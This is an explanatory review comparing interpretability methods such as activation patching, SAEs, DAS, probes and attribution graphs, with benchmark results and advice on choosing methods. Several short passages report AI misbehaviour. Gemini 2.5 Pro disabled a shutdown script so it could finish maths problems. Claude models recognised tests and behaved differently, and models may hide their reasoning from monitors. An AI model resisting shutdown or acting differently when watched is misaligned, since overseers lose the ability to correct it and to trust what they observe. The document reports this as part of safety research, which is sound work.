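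Exact patching only sometimes beat EAP, even though EAP only estimates its results. On a measure where lower is better, exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where a refined version of EAP scored 0.02. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true connections worse than chance (0.28, against 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best method; higher is better here). Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

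The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find a variable, such as the carry in addition. For "17+25", the model should carry a 1 and answer 42. If an experimenter replaces the supposed carry variable with its value from "30+47", which has no carry, the answer should become 32. The score is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later round of entries to the benchmark. The table gives results for three variables in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers.

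| What the experimenter swaps | Position of the correct choice | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 46% | 53% | 35% |
| Selected SAE entries | 58% | 64% | 38% |
| Selected single dimensions | 66% | 68% | 47% |
| DAS directions | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | No entry | 84% | 53% |
| DAS with a small neural network | 81% | 83% | No entry |

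SAE entries did no better than the raw dimensions of the activation vector when researchers selected both with the same supervised procedure. DAS was usually the best of the original methods, with exceptions such as the carried 1 in Gemma-2, where raw dimensions scored 33% and DAS scored 31%.

The two new versions of DAS improved most of these scores, but Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn a variable that the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. The small network did no better overall than the simple non-linear step, so there is little reason to accept its extra risk.

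For circuits, one team averaged the scores of several methods. In GPT-2 small, this raised CPR on the "John and Mary" task to 2.43, from 1.85 for the strongest single EAP variant, while CMD stayed at about 0.03. A CPR above 1 means that, on average, the circuits favoured the correct answer more strongly than the full model did. Another team resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign, which often gave excellent CMD scores. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best, and did not compare how much compute the methods needed.

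*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests two tasks closer to everyday use, detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. It uses 500 concepts for each task and two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. Supervised methods have 144 training examples per concept. The detection tests include texts that use a related word in the wrong sense, so a detector for the Golden Gate Bridge might have to ignore a dental bridge. For steering, a language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent response full of the concept still gets 0 if it ignores the instruction.

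Prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means, which was used to find the sentiment direction, was among the best methods for detection but lagged behind prompting for steering. SAEs were not competitive at either task. A new method that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks at once was competitive at both.

The SAE result partly reflects how researchers chose and labeled the entries. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label them, and the SAEs then steered nearly as well as AxBench's reference for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. This supports using SAEs as a source of steering vectors, but the procedure needs the supervision that SAEs were meant to avoid.

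*SAEBench* (2025) has the narrower purpose of helping researchers choose between SAEs. Its eight or so evaluations include detecting a concept from a few entries, removing knowledge, removing a spurious correlation, and checking for feature absorption. Because it compares only SAEs, it can't show whether an SAE is a better choice than a probe.

A method's category only partly predicted its score. Methods that intervene generally found better circuits than the one that doesn't, but exact patching sometimes found worse circuits than its approximation. Finer units helped when connections replaced components, but not when SAE entries replaced single dimensions. Difference-in-means also ranked differently on detection and steering, although its unit was the same for both.

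Supervision probably predicted benchmark scores better than any of the four axes. DAS learns from the variable it is supposed to find, difference-in-means learns from labeled texts, and SAEs improved when researchers added supervision. It also helps when a method's setup resembles the test. DAS trains on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores, and EAP did better when its replacement values matched those in the evaluation. A high score is therefore most informative about tasks that resemble the benchmark.

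### Choosing a method for three jobs

A company that wants to flag hostile replies from its chatbot should choose a method by its robustness, because the detector has to work on conversations that nobody has labeled. Causal influence hardly matters. A probe or mean-difference direction is the natural candidate, since it needs very little computation. If there are no labeled replies to learn from, individual neurons are worth trying, since Shone and Dunlap found that they generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search.

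The best combination is to run a probe, which takes little compute, on every reply and a slower model only on the replies the probe flags. If the probe flags 2% of a million replies, the slower model processes 20,000. The company should also compare the probe with an ordinary text classifier, because hostility is usually visible in the reply itself. Transferability becomes important when the company replaces the chatbot's model. The company should then retest the probe, even if the new model is only a fine-tuned version of the old one.

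Suppose we want to explain why GPT-2 small classifies the review "I expected to hate this film, but I loved it" as negative, but gets it right when "like" replaces "hate". **Causal influence on this review** should decide the method, so activation patching is the best place to start. The review has 11 tokens, counting the comma, so patching the residual stream at every token and layer takes 11 × 12 = 132 runs. Patching each attention head takes another 144. The range entry under granularity also matters, because an average over thousands of reviews could easily miss the cause.

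Patching finds where the error arises but may not reveal what the activations represent. An SAE or a natural language autoencoder can suggest an interpretation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not explicitly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

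An investigation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how to combine interpretation with intervention. In multiple-choice questions, "harm pressure" reduced a model's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. Steering against a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%. The feature suggests an explanation for the wrong answers, and the recovery is causal evidence for that explanation, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

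For changing a behaviour, such as making replies less hostile, **causal influence** is again the most important rating, but the developer has to measure it over many prompts and check for damage to other abilities. Developers should usually try prompting first, given the AxBench results. Steering is more attractive when prompting fails or when users can get around the prompt. Robustness is the next rating to check, because the steering vectors that Braun and colleagues tested shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on about a third of questions.

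Combining a probe with an intervention can limit this damage. *Mechanist* reports an experiment in which models were told, for example, that James wrongly believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asked where it takes place. The models confused the true location with James's belief. The system ranked attention heads by their importance to each kind of question, then ablated the top-ranked heads to test them. Ablating one head in Pythia-1B reduced accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34, while ablating random heads changed little.

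A probe then identified the kind of question, and the system amplified only the matching heads. In Pythia-410M, this produced a net gain of 15.3%, compared with 1.6% for a hint in the prompt, and made only 1.4% of previously correct answers wrong. In Pythia-2.8B, the gain was 3.5%, compared with 0.1% for the hint. Prompting did best in AxBench, but AxBench used models trained to follow instructions, unlike the Pythia models. A prompt is therefore still the better first thing to try for a developer working with a modern chatbot.

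### Letting an AI system choose

*Mechanist*, published in August 2026, also turns classification into a practical tool. Its library sorts 32 methods into eleven families, and an AI agent consults the library when it designs an experiment. The families are:

- reading activations through the model's vocabulary, as the logit lens does
- ranking parts by the size of their weights or activations
- directions in activations or weights, including steering vectors
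- probing
- feature dictionaries, including SAEs
- gradients
- causal attribution, including patching and ablation
- circuit discovery
- SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the inputs
- neural feature learning, which studies the directions a trained network emphasises
- methods for models that process images.

Each family has notes on its strengths, limits and suitable uses. According to its notes, ranking by size is suitable for initial screening, but a large activation may not be necessary for a behaviour. Each method comes with code, instructions and a list of common failures and possible fixes, so the agent can switch methods if an analysis doesn't work.

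The researchers tested the whole system on claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. Mechanist and two other AI systems had to design and run an experiment to test each claim, without seeing the paper or its code. Three human experts gave Mechanist 83.3% for experimental design, which includes whether the method suited the claim. Across four criteria, Mechanist scored about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. One experiment needed a specialised way of finding a steering direction. Mechanist used it, while Claude Code used a more common technique and did not tune the steering strength.

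This is encouraging, but it does not show that sorting methods into families improved the choice of method. The design score also covers controls, measures and tuning, and Mechanist differs from Claude Code in several other ways. The reported ablation removed the system's database of papers, not its method library, and measured the diversity of its hypotheses. A direct test would give the same agent the same 32 methods with and without the families and their notes, then compare its choices.

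### Choosing by results on a task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to choose methods by their results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In their approach, called pragmatic interpretability, a researcher chooses an important safety goal and then a proxy task for it that can be studied on current models. The researcher first tries simple methods, including prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and uses a more complicated method only if these fail.

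Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat the simpler vector, despite years of work on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws the same lesson from this case.

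Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish some maths problems, the DeepMind team read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied.

The team also regrets that in 2024 it judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Proxy tasks were more informative, and their results mostly refuted the team's prediction that probes built on SAE entries would work better on unfamiliar data. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

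*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable parts and explaining how they interact. It now gives more attention to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to how they solve problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also increasingly investigates why models have misbehaved.

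*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who compare every method with simple baselines will keep any method that beats the baseline, even if it explains nothing. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would prove useful. Nanda, Engels and colleagues agree that part of the field should pursue open-ended research, but think too many researchers already prefer it.

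In the benchmarks, exact patching lost to an approximation, and SAE entries did no better than single dimensions. The four axes would not have predicted either result. This supports the pragmatic side's view that running a realistic test is better than choosing from a table, at least when the test takes little time and compute.

A team still needs classification to decide what to test and how far to trust the result. If it wants to explain an answer, it can tell before running anything that a probe alone would not be sufficient evidence. The ratings also help the team choose controls. For example, a reader can't interpret the 8% in the Sonnet 4.5 audit without knowing what effect random vectors of the same length would have had.

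The robustness and transferability ratings are most valuable when researchers can't test a method on their real goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a proxy task by catching explicit statements such as "I should lie now", yet miss strategic deception. Readers could not see this from the score alone. If the robustness entry listed only explicit lies, they would see that nobody had tested the detector on strategic deception, and if the transferability cell were empty, they would see that nobody had tried it on another model.

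## Where the ratings miss real differences between methods

A comparison table gives each method one set of ratings, based on particular experiments. The same method can rate differently from one experiment to another, and two methods with the same ratings can still differ in ways that matter when choosing between them.

### One feature, three experiments

In an invented example, a researcher trains an SAE on GPT-2 small and finds an entry that is active on 90 of 100 positive reviews and 5 of 100 negative ones. This association does not show how much causal influence the entry has. The researcher then sets the entry to zero on the positive reviews, and the model's classification changes for 4 of them, which is evidence of a small causal influence. When the researcher instead adds the entry's direction to the negative reviews at ten times its usual strength, 60 classifications change. This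 intervention shows a large influence, but like any steering result, it leaves open whether the model normally uses the direction.

The model, the dictionary and the entry stayed the same, so no single rating for "SAEs" could fit all three experiments. A researcher can ablate an SAE entry or patch along a probe's direction, so "causal" describes those experiments better than it describes the methods. Supporters of SAEs and of causal methods such as DAS often overlook this and argue as if the two were rivals with fixed strengths.

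A row's label needs a verb, such as "observed", "ablated" or "amplified", if changing the verb would change the rating. An example is "SAE entry, ablated on positive film reviews". Labels this specific could require a separate row for every experiment, and the table would then no longer help anyone choose a method. General ratings are still useful for planning because they show what a method provides before any follow-up work, but they shouldn't count as evidence for a particular claim.

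### Coarse results that look robust

Robustness depends partly on granularity, because a less specific result is easier to repeat. As another invented example, suppose a method identifies the most important attention head in GPT-2 small, but two heads in layer 8 matter almost equally, so each run returns one of them at random. If the method reported only the head's layer, every run would return layer 8.

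| What the researcher reports | Agreement between two runs | Agreement if runs picked at random | Heads left to consider after many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 50% | 0.7% | 2 |
| The layer | 100% | 8.3% | 12 |

The layer scores higher on robustness, but the less stable result is more informative. Coarse units can also inflate the causal influence score, as happens when researchers patch the whole residual stream.

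*CircuitSteer* (2026), for example, found circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and combined the features into steering vectors that reduce toxic or sycophantic replies. Repeating the procedure on a second random draw of examples produced a toxicity circuit that overlapped with the first by 0.77 in edges and 0.86 in nodes. For sycophancy, the overlaps were 0.58 and 0.62. Nodes describe a circuit more coarsely than edges do, since two circuits can contain the same features but connect them differently.

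The steering vectors were very similar between draws, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.58 for the circuits, because the two measures have different scales. The effect on behaviour barely changed, which is better evidence that the vectors were more stable, though two draws are too few to measure the spread well. *CircuitSteer* attributes this stability to averaging, since each vector combines the directions of many features and replacing a few of them makes little difference.

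Coarse results are not always stable. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes, training each design from four seeds. Each seed produces different weights, so comparing them tests transferability. Across seeds, the explanations matched on the most important stop only about half the time. They matched on the dominant family of features 95% to 99% of the time for one design, but only about 63% for some others, whose decisions drew on a wider mix of features.

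Robustness can also depend on whether a learned unit matches an existing component of the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. In most configurations, more than half of the features that reappeared across seeds were "neuron features", which correspond to individual neurons in the model. Wider transcoders added few new stable features. A transcoder's good robustness score may therefore be mostly due to its neuron features.

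If a method's robustness score rises whenever someone merges its units, the score probably reflects the choice of units more than the method. Researchers can report agreement at two or three levels of detail, each with its own chance baseline, and state the finest level at which the result holds. Merging is still reasonable when a coarse answer is enough, such as when deciding which layer to retrain.

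### How attribution graphs combine several methods

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that lead a model to a particular output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model at Anthropic. One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG". The method has five steps:

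1. **Train a replacement.** A cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer.
2. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** The researchers add error terms equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run.
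3. **Calculate the edges with gradients.** The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the input of $t$. If $a_s$ is 2 and $w_{s \to t}$ is 1.5, the edge is 3. Because step 2 made these interactions linear, the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
4. **Prune the graph.** Removing weak nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
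5. **Intervene on the original model.** The researchers suppress a group of features and check whether the features and outputs that depend on it in the graph change as predicted. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened a group that promotes "DA", as the graph implied.

This method would fit under feature discovery, gradient attribution, circuit discovery or causal intervention, and its causal rating depends on which step is rated. The edges describe causal effects exactly within the corrected replacement model, but only the last step provides causal evidence about the original model.

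**The replacement is the main limit on the causal claim.** Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's next token on only 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts where the model was wrong or very confident. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that with the corrections, the outputs match perfectly, but only on the prompt that supplied the error terms. Even a perfect match does not show that the mechanisms are the same. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in very different ways.

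*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step circuits. The output was right, but the explanation lost the intermediate steps. It is still unclear how often this happens in language models, and the researchers are adding more case studies.

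Ameisen and colleagues report a possible case in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path through seven Copenhagen features and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. A graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features in the first layer and did not show the reinforcement. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the model really works through those steps.

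Similar outputs are weak evidence that a replacement model computes them the way the original does. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, and the images remained qualitatively the same. The researchers conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The result shows that the replacement preserves much of the information the generator needs, but the original generator may still compute its images differently. Ablating features inside the corrected replacement would not help much either, because the graph describes that replacement, so the features have to be ablated in the original model.

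Those tests support short paths fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made matching changes in the replacement and original models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of edges needs more checking than a short one.

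Another gap arises because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph showed that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. The intervention tests also held attention fixed, so they could not detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

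In a joint review of circuit research, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others from several laboratories point out that attribution graphs explain single runs rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Because the features in a graph are fine-grained, they can also break up larger structures that are visible only across many features. For example, other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs for addition show what look like entries in a lookup table.

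When a paper reports causal edges in a replacement model trained to stand in for the original, readers need to know which results come from the original. Each step needs its own rating, and a claim can be no stronger than the weakest step it relies on. For example, the claim that suppressing the "Digital" features weakens the "DA" features on one prompt relies mainly on the final intervention, with attention held fixed. The broader claim that the model forms acronyms through these paths also relies on the replacement matching the original and on the result holding for other prompts.

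### Methods the axes do not fit

The four axes assume that a method studies an internal part of one trained model. At least four kinds of method strain that assumption:

- **Activation descriptions** use a language model to put activations into words. Besides the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Barez and colleagues cover LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model for this purpose.
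- **Model diffing** compares the internals of two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning.
- **Training-data attribution** estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. The cause is a document rather than an internal part, and the most direct test is to retrain without it, which produces a different model.
- **Weight decomposition** splits a network's weights into simpler parts, each of which ideally matters on only a few inputs. An experimenter can remove such a part, but can't patch in its value from another input, because the weights are always the same.

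The axes work less well for methods that describe activations in text. Suppose a method describes one activation as "a hostile film review, written ironically". The unit is coarse because it is the whole activation, but the description makes two specific claims about it. To measure causal influence, a researcher could change "hostile" to "friendly", rebuild the activation from the edited text and insert it into the model. The right baseline is an activation rebuilt from the unedited text, because rebuilding introduces its own errors.

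Rating robustness requires a rule for deciding when two descriptions mean the same thing, since "an angry review" and "the writer disliked the film" share no words. Transferability is easier to rate because the usual tests still apply. None of the four ratings would show that the description was right about "hostile" and wrong about "ironically", so the best solution is to split it into separate claims and rate each one.

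Model diffing raises different difficulties. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds attribution graphs of the difference in computation between a base model and a model trained for reasoning. Each unit is a feature of that difference, and the base model serves only as a medium through which these features interact. The edges therefore include indirect effects that pass through the base model's MLPs. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, edges show only direct effects between features, so edges of the same size can mean different things in the two kinds of graph.

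To rate causal influence, the researcher has to say which model the intervention changes. For the attribution graphs in that study, the responses came from the base model with the adapter added, so the result still needs to be tested in the reasoning model itself. Transferability covers several questions, including whether the same difference appears when another team trains the same base model for reasoning, and whether it appears when a different base model gets the same training. One cell can't represent both answers without more explanation.

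In all these cases, having to redefine an axis to fill its cell is a warning sign, and "does not apply" is then more informative than a forced rating. Trying the axes first is still useful because it shows which test is missing.

### Equal ratings and very different projects

In the next invented example, a team compares the mean difference between positive and negative reviews with an SAE entry for praise. The two methods have the same ratings on all four axes, but the team would probably clearly prefer one.

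| | Mean difference | SAE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | 1 direction | 1 direction |
| Causal influence | Ablation changes 40% of verdicts | Ablation changes 40% of verdicts |
| Robustness | 35% on hotel reviews | 35% on hotel reviews |
| Transferability | Procedure works in 3 of 3 models | Procedure works in 3 of 3 models |
| Labels needed | 200 reviews | None for training, some to choose the entry |
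| Computation | 200 short runs | Training a dictionary on a large collection of text |
| Coverage beyond sentiment | None | Thousands of other entries |
| Help for a reader | A score for each review | Texts that activate the entry |

The mean difference is the better choice for a team that only wants to study sentiment and has labeled reviews. A team that doesn't know what it is looking for has a good reason to train a dictionary, though this can take substantial resources. According to Lindsey and colleagues, storing the activations of a Llama model with about one billion parameters, for a billion tokens at every layer, takes more than 130 terabytes, although researchers can avoid this by keeping only a small portion at a time. A team can avoid most of the work of training if another group has already published a suitable dictionary.

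Completeness and usefulness to a reader often conflict. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym prompt to different degrees, keeping the model, prompt and type of unit the same. Its completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27, where 1 would mean that no influence came from errors or removed nodes. The 236-node graph was the most complete of the three, but few people could hold that many nodes in mind at once.

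The circuits that researchers explain can be much less complete than their headline results suggest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work on circuits of dictionary features in which the circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Readers should check that a reported faithfulness score is for the same circuit as the explanation.

The ratings also miss differences in how much effort went into tuning each method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that published comparisons of transcoders and SAEs rank them differently. In Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release, for example, transcoders performed worse than SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. One possible reason for the disagreement is that researchers tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with.

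The simplest way to find a missing axis is to ask whether the people who will use the result would be happy to pick at random between equally rated methods. If not, the difference that matters to them needs a column. Too many columns would make the table hard to use, so cost and labels can go in a separate note about the project. Completeness should appear next to causal influence, because readers can easily mistake a large effect for a full explanation.

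### What "mechanistic" does and doesn't tell a reader

Broad labels hide even more differences than a row of ratings does. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes post-hoc methods in a table as "correlational, approximate" and mechanistic methods as "causal, structurally grounded". The causal label is reasonable for activation patching, one of the paper's examples, but misleading for an SAE entry that nobody has ablated, which would get the label only because it belongs to the mechanistic category. "Post-hoc" is also a poor contrast to "mechanistic", because patching takes place after training too.

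Sengupta and colleagues warn in their text that interpretations may be "explanation theater" unless researchers validate them with ablations or other tests. The table leaves out this condition.

Part of the problem is that researchers do not agree on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses of the word:

| Use | What counts as mechanistic | Would a sentiment probe count? |
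|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations | Not without an intervention |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community | Only if someone from that community did it |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially language models | Yes |

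Much of the confusion comes from the field's history. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight important pixels. Researchers inspired by that work later turned to language models, where an older community was already using probes and causal interventions. Many of the newcomers came from AI safety and published on forums, so the two groups often missed each other's work. Gradients have since become a standard mechanistic tool, including in attribution graphs. *Unboxing the Black Box* similarly notes that probing predates the field but now often counts as part of it.

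Classifying methods by research community can produce odd results. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2022 guide in which Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the model-editing paper he credited for the technique. Many language-model researchers now use the label regardless of their background, partly because it attracts students and funding.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, which requires explanations to be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe the causal process from end to end, and be falsifiable. This would make the label more informative but would also exclude much of the field's best-known work. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B". These heads are only one part of the path from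 input to output, so describing them alone would not meet an end-to-end requirement.

It is probably too late to enforce one definition. When a label seems to be used in place of evidence, a reader can replace it with a sentence that states what the researchers changed, in which model, and what happened. If no such sentence can be written, the evidence is an association, whatever the method's category.

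A 2026 taxonomy from a neighbouring field is a good model of how to state a classification's limits. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare methods that divide the credit for a prediction among input features, such as the words in a review. They exclude mechanistic interpretability because it asks what a model computes rather than which inputs mattered. They describe their taxonomy as a conceptual comparison, not an empirical ranking, and list four limitations:

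- They selected their 105 sources for relevance and did not try to cover the whole literature.
- Many methods have several versions, so some classifications depend on which version they treated as standard.
- A property found with images may not hold for text or other data.
- Faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people are different things, and no measure of one can replace the others.

They also mark entries that hold only under certain conditions, and an appendix gives the reasons for individual ratings. A table of sentiment methods needs similar notes. For example, its entry for circuit discovery should state whether the researchers patched each connection or estimated the effects.

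Sarpong and Commey acknowledge that their table reflects their own reading of each method, so a second person should rate the same experiments independently. This is especially important for causal evidence, where even AI raters with fixed instructions often disagreed in the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues.
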